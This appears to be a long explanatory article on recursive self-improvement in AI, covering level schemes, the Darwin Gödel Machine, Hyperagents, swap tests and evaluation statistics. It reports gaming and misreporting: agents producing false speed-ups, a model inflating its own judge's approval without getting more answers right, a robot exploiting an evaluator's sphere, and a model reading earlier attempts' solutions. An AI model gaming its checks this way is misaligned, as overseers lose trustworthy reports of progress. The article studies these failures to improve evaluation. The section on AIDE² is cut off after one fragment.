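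The preprint also lists OpenAI's self-improving tax agent, but only as a candidate for Level 4. Tax work suits this kind of learning because accountants review returns before filing them, and the agent can learn from their corrections. Such an agent reaches Level 4 if it works out for itself why an accountant changed an entry, makes a lasting change to itself, and uses that change on later returns. If engineers instead read the corrections and decide which ones should change the agent, it is only supplying them with data and falls short of the level. The agent would also need a way to discard what it has learned when it no longer applies, because tax rules change from year to year.

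### Industrial case studies

The preprint includes case studies from companies, and Jiqizhixin's article presents several of them as evidence that RSI already brings practical benefits. Most are before-and-after comparisons, and none of the results below has a control group to show how much the improvement loop itself contributed. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that evaluation should not start with the size of the gain, because a loop with a weak judge produces a worse system with a higher score.

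The largest change was at Humanlaya, a data company. Over four rounds, its rate of critical defects fell 59 percent, from 9.0 to 3.7 percent, and handling time fell 44 percent, from 48 to 27 minutes. But people also get better at similar work over four rounds, and later jobs may have been easier. Humanlaya could check whether changes to the system caused the improvement by giving a random half of the final round's jobs to the first version. If each round had 100 jobs, the number with defects would have fallen from 9 to about 4, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 jobs per round, it would have fallen from 90 to 37, which is much less likely to be chance.

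Tencent's Hunyuan team worked on nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training a chat model from scratch. The team reduced the model's error from 0.9109 to 0.9015 *bits per byte*. The measure is the number of bits a model needs to encode a text, divided by the text's length in bytes:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ *p*(token) / number of bytes

Here *p*(token) is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that predicts well needs fewer bits, and dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models fairly when they split words differently. On a page of 2,000 bytes, the Hunyuan result saves about 19 bits out of 1,822, or 1 percent.

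A gain of 1 percent can be real and useful in language modelling, where good recipes leave little room for improvement, but it can also come from luck. Training runs with the same settings end with slightly different scores because they start from different random numbers, so a loop that tries many changes and keeps the best score will keep some changes because of lucky runs. In Karpathy's own *autoresearch* project, for example, an agent edits the training script, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the bits per byte fall. Otherwise it restores the old script. Tencent's setup may have differed, but the remedy is still to train the old and new recipes several times each and compare them on text not used in the search.

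ForgeStencil, from the Beijing company ModelBest, made programs run 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. (In computing, a stencil is a calculation that updates every point of a grid from its neighbours, as in simulations of weather or fluids.) How impressive that is depends on the original code, since code that an expert has already tuned is much harder to speed up than a first draft. Speed is easy to measure, but a program can also run faster by skipping part of its work. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 mentions that early versions of AIDE², an agent that rewrites a research agent's code, produced many false speed-ups on programs for graphics chips.

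Even a correct speed-up may matter little to the whole system. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them, made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. Total training time fell by only about 1 percent, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes, because the rest of the training was no faster. Researchers would likewise have to measure how a ForgeStencil result changes the time or cost of a complete job before they could say how much it helps the next round of improvement.

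Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, contributed a case on its recommender, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. Recommenders get plenty of feedback, but they also shape it, because users can click only on what the software shows them. If a revised recommender promotes sensational posts, clicks may go up in the first week while users slowly lose interest. The company would therefore need a randomised comparison that lasts long enough to show whether people come back.

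Theseus Labs, one of the authors' organisations, supplied experiments on agents' workspaces. A rerun by an outside team using its own tasks would provide stronger evidence than further runs by the company.

None of these results reveals who chose the changes, so none of them settles a level.

### A robotics team grades its own system

The robotics paper *Compile Once, Run Cheap* bases its claim to the first three levels on the repair stage. In this stage, a language model writes each new version of a robot's skill from the previous version and the record of how that version failed.

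The repair stage mattered less than one might expect from the grade. Four of the seven tasks yielded a total of seven finished skills, and five of those skills met the targets in the model's first draft. Those five cost $4.29 to $8.22 each to write, but the average for a finished skill was $55 when the team included its failed attempts. No skill for the other three tasks passed the final test, which required 95 percent success and no safety stops. On the hardest of these tasks, the skills succeeded in 78 to 95 of 100 trials but triggered 3 to 16 safety stops.

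The team also found that a model with broad access to the computer would read the work from earlier attempts when nothing stopped it, so they isolated the model and audited its sessions. Anyone grading a system at Level 2 or above should check for the same problem, since an improvement that appears to come from the system's own diagnosis may be copied from someone else's solution.

The team does not claim Level 4, and the design rules it out. Once a skill passes, the researchers freeze it, and software checks before every run that its files have not changed, so the robot can no longer learn from its work. In return, it no longer needs the expensive model that wrote the skill. On new layouts, the frozen skills tested for reuse succeeded in 148 of 150 trials with no language model running, and in 147 of 150 when a cheap model called them. A factory owner might reasonably prefer such a robot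 to one at a higher level.

The team says explicitly that it does not claim Level 5 for its system. The system's skills change from version to version, but the model that repairs them keeps the same weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosis, so it does not get better at repairing them.

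## Candidates for Level 5

The preprint names three systems that come closer to Level 5 than the robot does: the Darwin Gödel Machine, Meta's Hyperagents and Weco AI's AIDE². According to Jiqizhixin, the researchers call them candidates rather than confirmed cases. All three rewrite the harness around a language model and leave the model's weights unchanged. They differ in whether the rewritten agent then makes the next change.

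### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses benchmark tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. It begins with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran the following cycle 80 times:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
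2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On one benchmark, the best agents attempt 200 in all.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

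A low-scoring agent is less likely to be chosen as a parent, but it stays in the archive. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, so a loop that kept only the current best agent would have discarded them.

The DGM raised its agent's score from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. These scores are dated because the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but the improvements the loop found were fairly general. The agent learned to view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved harness solved 59.5 percent of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the original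 harness.

Two comparison runs each removed one part of the design. Without the archive, every change built on the latest agent, so one bad change held back the ones after it. In the other run, the original agent did all the editing, and progress soon tapered off. This second result is relevant to Level 5 because it suggests that the improved agents were also better editors. It doesn't isolate editing ability, though, because by the later rounds the agents being edited also differed from those in the run with the full design.

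The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also be better at changing its own code. This is plausible for programming but doubtful in almost any other field. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing itself. The DGM also uses a handwritten procedure to turn test results into an instruction for the next change. The agent can get better at carrying out these instructions, but it cannot revise the procedure.

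Later systems have kept the DGM's archive but changed other parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among the DGM's successors, rates an agent by the performance of its descendants, because an agent that codes well may produce descendants that perform poorly. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two designs on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. Starting from an agent that scored 60.0 percent, the DGM reached 86.7 percent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3 percent, a difference of one task.

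### Hyperagents and a test in a new field

A hyperagent has a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which changes the whole program, including the meta agent itself. The meta agent starts very simple. It receives the location of the code, the results so far and the number of rounds left, and may modify anything at that location. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues combined this design with the DGM's archive.

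On Polyglot, the combined system improved about as much as the original DGM, from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. The more interesting tests were outside programming. In one, agents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. In the other, they wrote reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The team ran each method five times and reported median scores on tasks that had played no part in the search:

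| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting score of 0.0 for paper review is misleading. The first agent failed because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning that format. Hyperagents did significantly better than the version that kept its original meta agent, but its lead over the hand-adapted DGM could be due to chance. The editable meta agent seems to have replaced the engineers who would otherwise have adapted the system to each field. Hyperagents also tended to find a better strategy in the robot test, where the goal was to raise the torso as high as possible. Its reward functions nearly always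 taught the robot to jump, while those from the adapted DGM often taught it only to stand tall.

To find out whether the meta agents had become better improvers, the team moved them to a field they had never worked in, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce better task agents, and the team froze it so that it could not improve during the test. The measure was

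imp@50 = (test score of the best agent produced) − (test score of the starting task agent)

The original meta agent had a median score of 0.0. Hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards scored 0.630. When the team transferred only the evolved meta agent and paired it with the original task agent, the score was 0.620. When they transferred only the task agent, it was 0.100. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the meta agent, the part that makes changes. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM runs gained nothing in the new field.

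This is the best evidence of improver gain among the three candidates. The evolved meta agents had built themselves a record of which changes had helped and a memory of written conclusions, both of which are useful in any field. In one entry from the paper-review runs, an agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

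The size of the gain is harder to judge, because the starting agent again scored zero for failing to use the required format. An improver that never fixed this problem would look useless even if it was only slightly worse than one that did. Past experience gave the transferred hyperagents a head start, but those that began from scratch had largely caught up after 200 rounds in which the meta agents kept changing themselves. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the others reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

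The transfer test also leaves half of the case for recursion unproven. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* requires the improved improver to help produce its own next improvement. The test could not show this because the meta agents were frozen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE² and the agent that stayed outside

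Weco sells?

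## How to test whether improvement has become recursive

When someone claims that a system has reached Level 5, the Chinese researchers ask whether others can measure the gain independently, whether it lasts, whether it transfers to other tasks, and whether people can undo it. They also want any comparison to use equal resources, since an improver with twice the computing time can look better just by trying twice as many changes.

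An independent measurement of the bug-fixing agent would use bugs it has never seen and tests it cannot edit. The engineers could restart the agent and test it again a month later to see whether a gain lasts, and try it on bugs in another programming language to see whether the gain transfers. If the agent has trained its model on repairs it made with the new search tool, deleting the tool would leave some of its effects in the weights, so the engineers would need saved copies of the whole system to undo the change.

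A good search tool could pass all four tests by helping with unseen bugs, surviving a restart, working in other languages and being cleanly removable, yet leave the agent no better at finding its next improvement. The questions therefore test for Level 5 only if "the gain" means a gain in the agent's ability to find improvements. Reversibility is a question about control, because an improver could get better in a way that nobody can reverse. The requirement for equal budgets comes closest to testing for recursion. The preprint *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* says it covers experiments that compare an original improvement mechanism with its revised version at the same budget.

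### Five claims and the evidence each needs

Chen and colleagues separate five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems and match each one to a test. *Held-out tasks* are tasks that nobody used to decide which changes to keep, which version to report or how to tune the settings. An *audit* checks the claimed improvement on held-out tasks, using a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the loop's own evaluator.

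| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one in an audit with equal evaluation budgets | A rise in the score that guided the loop, or a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation over rounds | Audited scores for each retained round on a fixed set of tasks | An audit of the last version only |
| Repeatability | At least two complete reruns of the loop, each with an audit, and the spread between them | Several evaluations of one finished system |
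| Improver gain | Earlier and later improvers work on the same starting system with the same budget, and an audit compares the results | A better product, a longer run, or permission to edit the improver |
| Compounding | Repeated tests of this kind in which the improver's advantage grows over a stated period, with the total cost | Accelerating scores in the loop, or a few successful rounds |

A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three claims. Improvement becomes recursive only with improver gain, and compounding also requires the gains to get larger. The claims don't build on one another, however. A later improver can be better than an earlier one even though the run has stalled, for instance because the system is already close to the best possible score. Researchers who claim only a better product don't need evidence for the other claims.

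ECG-RSI, a system for reading electrocardiograms, shows why accumulation needs an audit at every round. Over three rounds, its error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.63 to 21.33 percent. But on seven external benchmarks, the gain per round shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then to 0.38, and results on three of them got worse in the last round. Auditing only the final version would have shown a large gain, but not that progress had almost stopped.

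One successful run doesn't show that an improvement is repeatable. The developers of MedForge-RSI, which detects faked medical images, found that their best result from a single run often failed to recur with other random seeds. Two successful reruns are better evidence than one, but they don't establish how often the loop works. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to state what they are estimating, such as the average gain or the probability of any gain, and how precise the estimate is.

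"Equal budgets" should mean that two finished agents get the same computation when they attempt the test, and that two improvers get the same computation when they search for changes. Matching the number of proposals is not enough, because one improver may use ten times as many tokens per proposal as the other. The loop should also be compared with a simpler use of its whole budget, such as running the initial agent many times and keeping the best attempt, because the loop has added nothing if the simpler method works as well.

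### The swap test

The test for improver gain is the *swap test*, which Hao Wu and colleagues call a "paired probe" in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. It takes an improver out of its place in the run and applies it to a system it would not otherwise have met:

1. Save the starting system, and save the improver at an early and a late point in the run.
2. Attach each improver to an identical copy of the starting system. Freeze both improvers so that neither changes during the test.
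3. Give both the same budget, and state what is equal (tokens, computing time or money).
4. Let each improver produce a successor. Repeat this several times from the same start.
5. Audit all the successors on the same held-out tasks.
6. Compare the averages, and check whether the difference exceeds the usual variation between runs.

The second step requires deciding which parts belong to the improver. For robots, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* keeps the action policy and its memory identical at the start, and treats the update code and the improver's own parameters and memory as part of the improver. The bug-fixing agent's search tool is part of both the improver and the agent being improved, so the late improver could use the new tool for editing while the agent it edits keeps the old one.

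The same survey proposes two versions of the comparison. In the first, both improvers learn from the same recorded experience, which tests how well they use it. In the second, each gathers its own experience, which also tests how well it chooses what to gather. If an improver tied the first and won the second, its advantage would lie in choosing what experience to gather.

In the following example, all the numbers are invented. A run takes an agent from 40 to 60 percent on held-out bugs. The engineers go back to the agent that scored 40 and give the early and the late improver three attempts each, with equal budgets:

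| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early improver | 46 | 47 | 45 | 46.0 |
| Late improver | 46 | 48 | 45 | 46.3 |

The product improved by 20 points, but the improver showed no clear improvement. The averages for its two versions differ by a third of a point, while attempts by the same version differ by two or three. Six attempts are too few to rule out a small advantage, since a 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +3.5 points, but the engineers have no grounds for claiming effective Level 5. If the agent rewrote its own procedure and used the new one, they can claim structural Level 5 and a much better agent.

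The result also depends on the starting point. A late improver may have learned to fix the subtle faults of a strong agent but do little to improve a weak one. The engineers could repeat the test starting from the agent that scored 60, or choose several starting systems in advance and average the results.

A real example is MetaRSI, a system that updates its own improvement procedure. Its developers made two copies of a released system, then improved one with the original improver and the other with the updated improver. Under the same budget, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In STOP, an earlier program that rewrites its own code for improving code, the rewritten improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so an improver's gains can depend on the underlying model. A swap test can also be inconclusive, as AIDE²'s was.

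Many researchers run a different experiment, like the DGM's, in which one loop may change its improver and another must keep the original. This measures whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but it does not isolate the improver's effect, because the two loops are soon working on different systems.

Showing that improvements compound would take a series of swap tests. If the second improver beat the first by one point, the third beat the second by two, and the fourth beat the third by four, all with the same resources, the gains would be growing. Wu and colleagues find that existing systems can improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that researchers have not yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

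### Selection among noisy results

A loop can report steady progress while nothing improves. Suppose an agent makes 99 changes to itself, none of which has any effect, and keeps a change whenever its test score beats the best so far. Scores vary by luck. The first change has a one-in-two chance of beating the original, the second has a one-in-three chance of being the best of three, and so on. On average the loop accepts

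1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 changes.

The reported gain grows as well. If the luck in each score is independent and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, Chen and colleagues calculate that the best of 100 scores will exceed the original by 2.51σ on average. For an agent that fixes 40 percent of 200 bugs, σ is about 3.5 points, so its score would appear to rise from 40 to nearly 49 percent, even though the average gain on held-out tasks would be zero.

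Real loops can do better or worse than these figures. Candidates are often tested on the same bugs, so their scores share some of the same luck. If they shared all of it, the loop would accept no useless changes. Lucky first scores do occur in practice. When 23 of the best candidates from Athanor, an agent that researches how to train models, were re-evaluated, 19 had a first score above the average of their later ones.

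Held-out tasks reveal the problem after a run. During a run, researchers can estimate it with a *null control*, which is the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Any apparent gain in the null control is due to selection. Researchers can also require stronger evidence before the loop accepts a change.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, worked out how strong that evidence must be when a loop reuses the same test. They identify three sources of false promotions, meaning accepted changes that are not real improvements. The loop picks the luckiest of several candidates in a round, each additional round brings another chance of a mistake, and later proposals respond to earlier results on the same test. Standard statistical corrections handle the first two but fail on the third because they assume that test results did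 not influence the design of the candidates.

Their method, REUSE, restricts what the improver learns from the test. It hears only which candidate won promotion, if any, and never sees a score. Every possible sequence of such decisions then leads to a definite set of next candidates, regardless of which tasks happen to be in the test. REUSE counts these sequences and divides a total error allowance α among all the comparisons that could arise. In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets

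δ = α / [*t*(*t*+1) · (*p*+1)(*p*+2) · C(*t*−1, *p*) · *K*^(*p*+1)],

where C(*t*−1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. The probability of even one false promotion in the whole run is then at most α.

REUSE compares the candidate with the current system only on tasks where their results differ. A candidate that is no better wins each of these with a probability of at most one half, so it would win 60 or more out of 100 less than 3 percent of the time. A candidate with 60 wins therefore passes an ordinary 5 percent test. But with α at 0.05 and eight candidates per round, REUSE allows a first-round comparison an error of only about 0.16 percent, and reserves part of that for estimating the size of the gain, so it does not accept the candidate.

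Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts forest cover from land data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. The team measured the true effect of every accepted change on 50,000 examples that the loop never used, and ran each method 30 times. With a reused test of 2,000 examples, the results included:

| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain (percentage points) |
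|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in the round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Population search that favours the best | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Ordinary 5 percent test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Same test, with the 5 percent split evenly over the run | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The population search had the highest rate of false promotions, at 20.7 percent, while REUSE had none. Taking the highest score in each round led to 75 false promotions but still produced a final program as good as REUSE's. The false promotions therefore did little harm to the final program in this experiment, but anyone who counted accepted changes as evidence of progress would have been wrong about one in five of them.

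REUSE probably did better than the evenly split test because it uses most of its error allowance early, when large improvements are still available. By round 100, after three promotions, the permitted error per comparison is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. If two programs disagree on 200 of 2,000 tasks, the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 points in the first round to about 6 points in round 100. A loop that progresses through many small steps would therefore need a far larger test. Sun and colleagues used only one classification task, so REUSE's performance with coding agents is unknown. Its guarantee also covers only the product, so the improver could fail to get better even in a run with no false promotions.

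### Errors shared by evaluator and auditor

New tasks help little if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the loop's evaluator. Suppose the evaluator is a language model that scores longer answers higher. The loop will learn to write longer answers, and an auditor with the same bias will confirm the improvement even on new tasks.

Chen and colleagues express this in a formula. If *b* is the evaluator's bias in favour of a system and λ is the share of that bias that the auditor has too, then on average

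audited gain − true gain = λ × (*b* of the final system − *b* of the initial system).

If the loop's changes raise the bias by 10 points and the auditor shares half of it, the audit overstates the gain by 5 points. With an independent auditor, λ is zero and the error disappears. A model from another company is not necessarily independent, because models from different companies can have the same biases.

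In one experiment, Chenyu Zhou trained a model on the verdicts of its own judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 percent. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, as did a strict panel of three. Comparing the answers with the known correct ones exposed the problem at once, whereas adding more judges would not have solved it.

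Errors of this kind also occur in robotics. In the robotics loop that never succeeded at its target task, every accepted change had passed replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. The evaluator for reaching movements drew a sphere around the target, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. The loop ran for 123 rounds, with about two human repairs to the harness for every skill change it accepted.

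An auditor therefore needs a reference whose errors are independent of the evaluator's, such as a program that checks the claimed property, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled answers. If a loop's own evaluator is on the audit panel, researchers can report the result with and without it. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves agents and their evaluators together, the proof-writing agent scored 4.03 without its own grader on the panel, which matched but did not beat the 4.08 scored by a human-designed system.

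If the loop also rewrites its evaluator during the run, scores from different rounds are not comparable, so researchers have to rescore every version on one fixed reference.

### A changed starting state

Even a perfect audit of every round can't show that the improver got better, because a run never applies its late improver to its early system. Larger gains in later rounds could come from a better improver or from a system that has become easier to improve.

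Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver, good or bad, adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the early improver works on A and the late one on B, the late improver's gain is eight times as large, although the two improvers are equally good. System B might have one formatting fault that spoils every answer, while A has many separate faults. The test therefore has to give both improvers identical starting systems, not just systems with equal scores.

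It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that an improver is getting worse when it is getting better. As an agent approaches a perfect score, its gains shrink because little remains to fix.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of a system completely determines which improver it has, no number of ordinary runs of the loop can show whether the improver makes a difference. In real loops, chance may occasionally pair different improvers with similar systems, but researchers can't count on it. A swap test creates these pairings deliberately.

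### What researchers test in practice

To find out how often researchers collect this evidence, Chen and colleagues searched arXiv on 17 October 2026 for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. They removed surveys, theory, opinion pieces and papers that never ran a loop, but kept studies whose loops failed. This left 114 studies, including 90 that describe their own systems as RSI. For each study, they recorded 30 features, such as what changes, which score guides the loop and whether the tasks are held out.

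Of the 90 RSI studies, 54 (60 percent) tested the final system on tasks that had not been used for any selection. Another 27 separated development from testing to some degree, but either used the test tasks to choose a version, held out only part of the main result, or did not say how the development and test tasks were related. The other nine reported results only on the tasks that guided the loop.

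Evidence about the process was rarer. Only 20 studies (22 percent) audited two or more complete runs, and 73 percent reported a single run or gave no number. Thirty-seven percent compared the loop with another use of the same budget, and 19 percent had a null control. Of the 45 studies that claimed accumulating gains, 27 audited the system across rounds or checkpoints.

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 included a related comparison, and the proposed method won in 22 of them. But only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starts with equal budgets. The later improver won in three of these, and the result was mixed in the fourth, STOP. Three more studies used identical starts but didn't state that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator instead of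 the improver.

The shortage of repeated runs is understandable, since one run may take weeks and cost a great deal. Cost explains less of the shortage of swap tests, because most of these researchers had already paid for a comparison. Many could have learned more about their improver by starting both arms of that comparison from the same saved system.

One weakness of the census itself is that a language model read the papers and proposed the first set of codes. To measure the problem, Chen and colleagues had a person code a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's answers. A third reader, who did not know which answers came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. One study later proved ineligible. Of the 22 RSI studies left in the sample, 45 percent had tested on tasks that had not been used for selection and 14 percent had audited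 repeated runs, compared with 60 and 22 percent in the full census.

The human check therefore supports the finding that repeated runs are rarer than held-out tests, but the 60 percent figure for held-out tests is probably too high. The sample has only 22 studies, so 14 percent is just three of them. The count of four out of 26 is more reliable because a separate coder, blind to the earlier answers, examined every study that claimed a better improver. The group is still small, and the 95 percent interval runs from 6 to 34 percent.

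The search also missed work that uses similar methods under another name. A test that researchers ran but did not report counts as absent in the census. Nobody independently checked which papers qualified. Practice may be improving. Among RSI studies posted from September onwards, 66 percent used tasks that played no part in selection, compared with 46 percent of earlier studies, but a difference of that size could be chance.

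For comparison, Chen and colleagues applied the same questions to 20 well-known works on self-improvement, most of which the search had not found. Five of the 20 audited repeated runs. Eight claimed a better improver, but only STOP met the strict standard for a swap test. Chen and colleagues ruled out Hyperagents because its transfer experiment moved the task agent along with the meta agent.

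## Estimating where self-improvement has most to gain

The Chinese researchers also estimated how much room for improvement remains in different fields of AI. Their measure is the Headroom-Closed Index (HCI), the share of the gap between a benchmark's early scores and a perfect 100 that AI systems have since closed:

HCI = (current score − baseline) / (100 − baseline) × 100

The baseline is the 90th percentile of scores from the benchmark's first year, so it reflects the stronger models of that year without depending on one exceptional result. If the baseline is 60 and the current score is 80, AI has gained 20 of the 40 available points, and the HCI is 50. A rise from 90 to 95 also gives an HCI of 50, so five points near the top of a test count as much as twenty lower down. This is reasonable if the last errors are the hardest to remove.

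A field's HCI is an average over its benchmarks, with each benchmark weighted by the square root of the number of models that have a score on it. If one benchmark has 100 models and an HCI of 80, and another has 25 models and an HCI of 50, their weights are 10 and 5, so the field's HCI is 70. A simple average would be 65, and weighting by the number of models would give 74.

According to Jiqizhixin's article, the researchers used 393 observations from ten fields between 2023 and 2026. That is about ten per field per year, so a few new results could change a field's score. The article lists 2026 scores of 91.9 for cybersecurity agents, 86.4 for frontier mathematics, 85.8 for graduate science, 52.6 for software engineering and 39.9 for agents that use tools.

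A high HCI may mean only that engineers closed the gap with larger models and better training data, so it is not evidence of self-improvement. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing self-improving systems, uses nearly the same formula. Its RSI-Index starts from the score of the system that enters the loop, so it measures only the change since then. The index falls below zero if the system gets worse, and it gives every benchmark equal weight.

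### The projection

To project what self-improvement might add, the researchers used a second formula:

R = 100 − 0.22 × (100 − HCI)

Here R is the HCI a field would reach. Software engineering has 47.4 points left to gain. The formula leaves 22 percent of that gap, or 10.4 points, which gives a projected HCI of 89.6. The same calculation for all five fields gives:

| Field | HCI in 2026 | Projected HCI | Gain |
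|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity agents | 91.9 | 98.2 | 6.3 |
| Frontier mathematics | 86.4 | 97.0 | 10.6 |
| Graduate science | 85.8 | 96.9 | 11.1 |
| Software engineering | 52.6 | 89.6 | 37.0 |
| Tool-using agents | 39.9 | 86.8 | 46.9 |

The formula guarantees that the weakest fields gain the most points, because every field closes 78 percent of its gap to 100 (R − HCI = 0.78 × (100 − HCI)). Replacing 0.22 with 0.5 would make the gains smaller but leave their order the same.

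The value of 0.22 is best treated as an assumption. It cannot be derived from the 393 observations alone, because they show how much scores have risen from all causes, and the share due to self-improvement is unknown.

Results from existing loops offer a rough check. On a single benchmark, closing 78 percent of the gap in HCI means closing 78 percent of the gap between the raw score and 100, because the baseline cancels out. Three recent sources give suitable before-and-after scores. In *RSI-Env* (2026), a system received only a broad goal, such as improving at agentic tasks or knowledge, and no feedback from the benchmarks. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), Tan, Sun and colleagues had six frontier models improve their own harnesses over three rounds. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, covers ELITE, Ren and colleagues' method for combining useful parts of several candidate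 agents.

| System and test | Before | After | Share of gap closed | Score if 78% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RSI-Env*, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 3% | 80.7 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 | 19% | 81.1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 | 38% | 82.4 |
| ELITE, SWE-bench Pro | 60.0 | 85.6 | 64% | 91.2 |
| Tan and colleagues, average of six models | 80.0 | 91.3 | 57% | 95.6 |
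| *RSI-Env*, SimpleQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 33% | 96.0 |

None of these loops closed 78 percent of the gap, and the shares vary too much for one constant to describe them. The system with the most room to improve gained the least, rising from 12.4 to 14.6 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. That is a gain of two tasks. A weak system may have plenty to gain but lack the skill to find improvements. However, the experiments used different models and budgets, and they provide little evidence of what a more capable improver might achieve.

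Gains in one field can also cause losses in another, which the projection does not account for. The *RSI-Env* run that raised the score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, lowered the score on a graduate science test to 53.0 percent.

Tan and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the idea that headroom matters. The two models with the lowest starting scores kept 43 and 63 percent of their first-round gain in the second round, while the other four kept 26 to 39 percent. But the average gain across all six models fell from 7.3 points to 2.8 and then 1.2, so the three rounds closed about 37, 22 and 12 percent of the gap remaining at the start of each round. The third gain was 43 percent of the second. If that ratio held in later rounds, the average score would level off near 92, with about 61 percent of the original gap closed.

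### Flawed and worn-out benchmarks

Some of the headroom may not exist. If the answer key is wrong on 5 of a benchmark's 100 questions, a system that answers everything correctly scores 95. With a baseline of 60, its HCI would be 87.5, and its projected gain would be another 9.8 points, which it could earn only by learning the key's mistakes.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, especially in software engineering. By August 2026 the best public score on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of repair tasks, was 97.0 percent, according to Tan and colleagues. Even with a baseline as high as 70, that benchmark would have an HCI of 90. The HCI of 52.6 for software engineering must therefore reflect harder tests, earlier scores or both.

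SWE-bench Pro is harder, but its scores depend heavily on the harness. When one organisation ran every model in the same harness, the best score on the public tasks was 59.1 percent, while developers using their own harnesses reported about 80 percent. With an invented baseline of 40 percent, the two scores give HCIs of 32 and 67. By November, the three self-improving agents in Ren and colleagues' comparison had scored between 85.6 and 88.3 percent on a sample of 60 tasks, so this benchmark may soon saturate as well.

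A model with a nearly perfect benchmark score may still have a lot to improve. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65 to 74 percent. The best model scored 38.8 percent when the test came out and 95.5 percent by August 2026. But the test provides the questions and a list of possible answers, while a working scientist has to find the question, design an experiment and decide whether to believe the result.

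Tan and colleagues compared easier, exam-like tests with tests closer to professional practice. In machine-learning research, the same agent scored 80.3 percent on the easiest group of competition problems and 42.2 percent on the hardest. In medicine, the best model scored 97.4 percent on licensing-exam questions, while the best published score on simulated consultations was 62.1 percent. This comparison probably overstates the gap in medicine, because the consultation score comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model.

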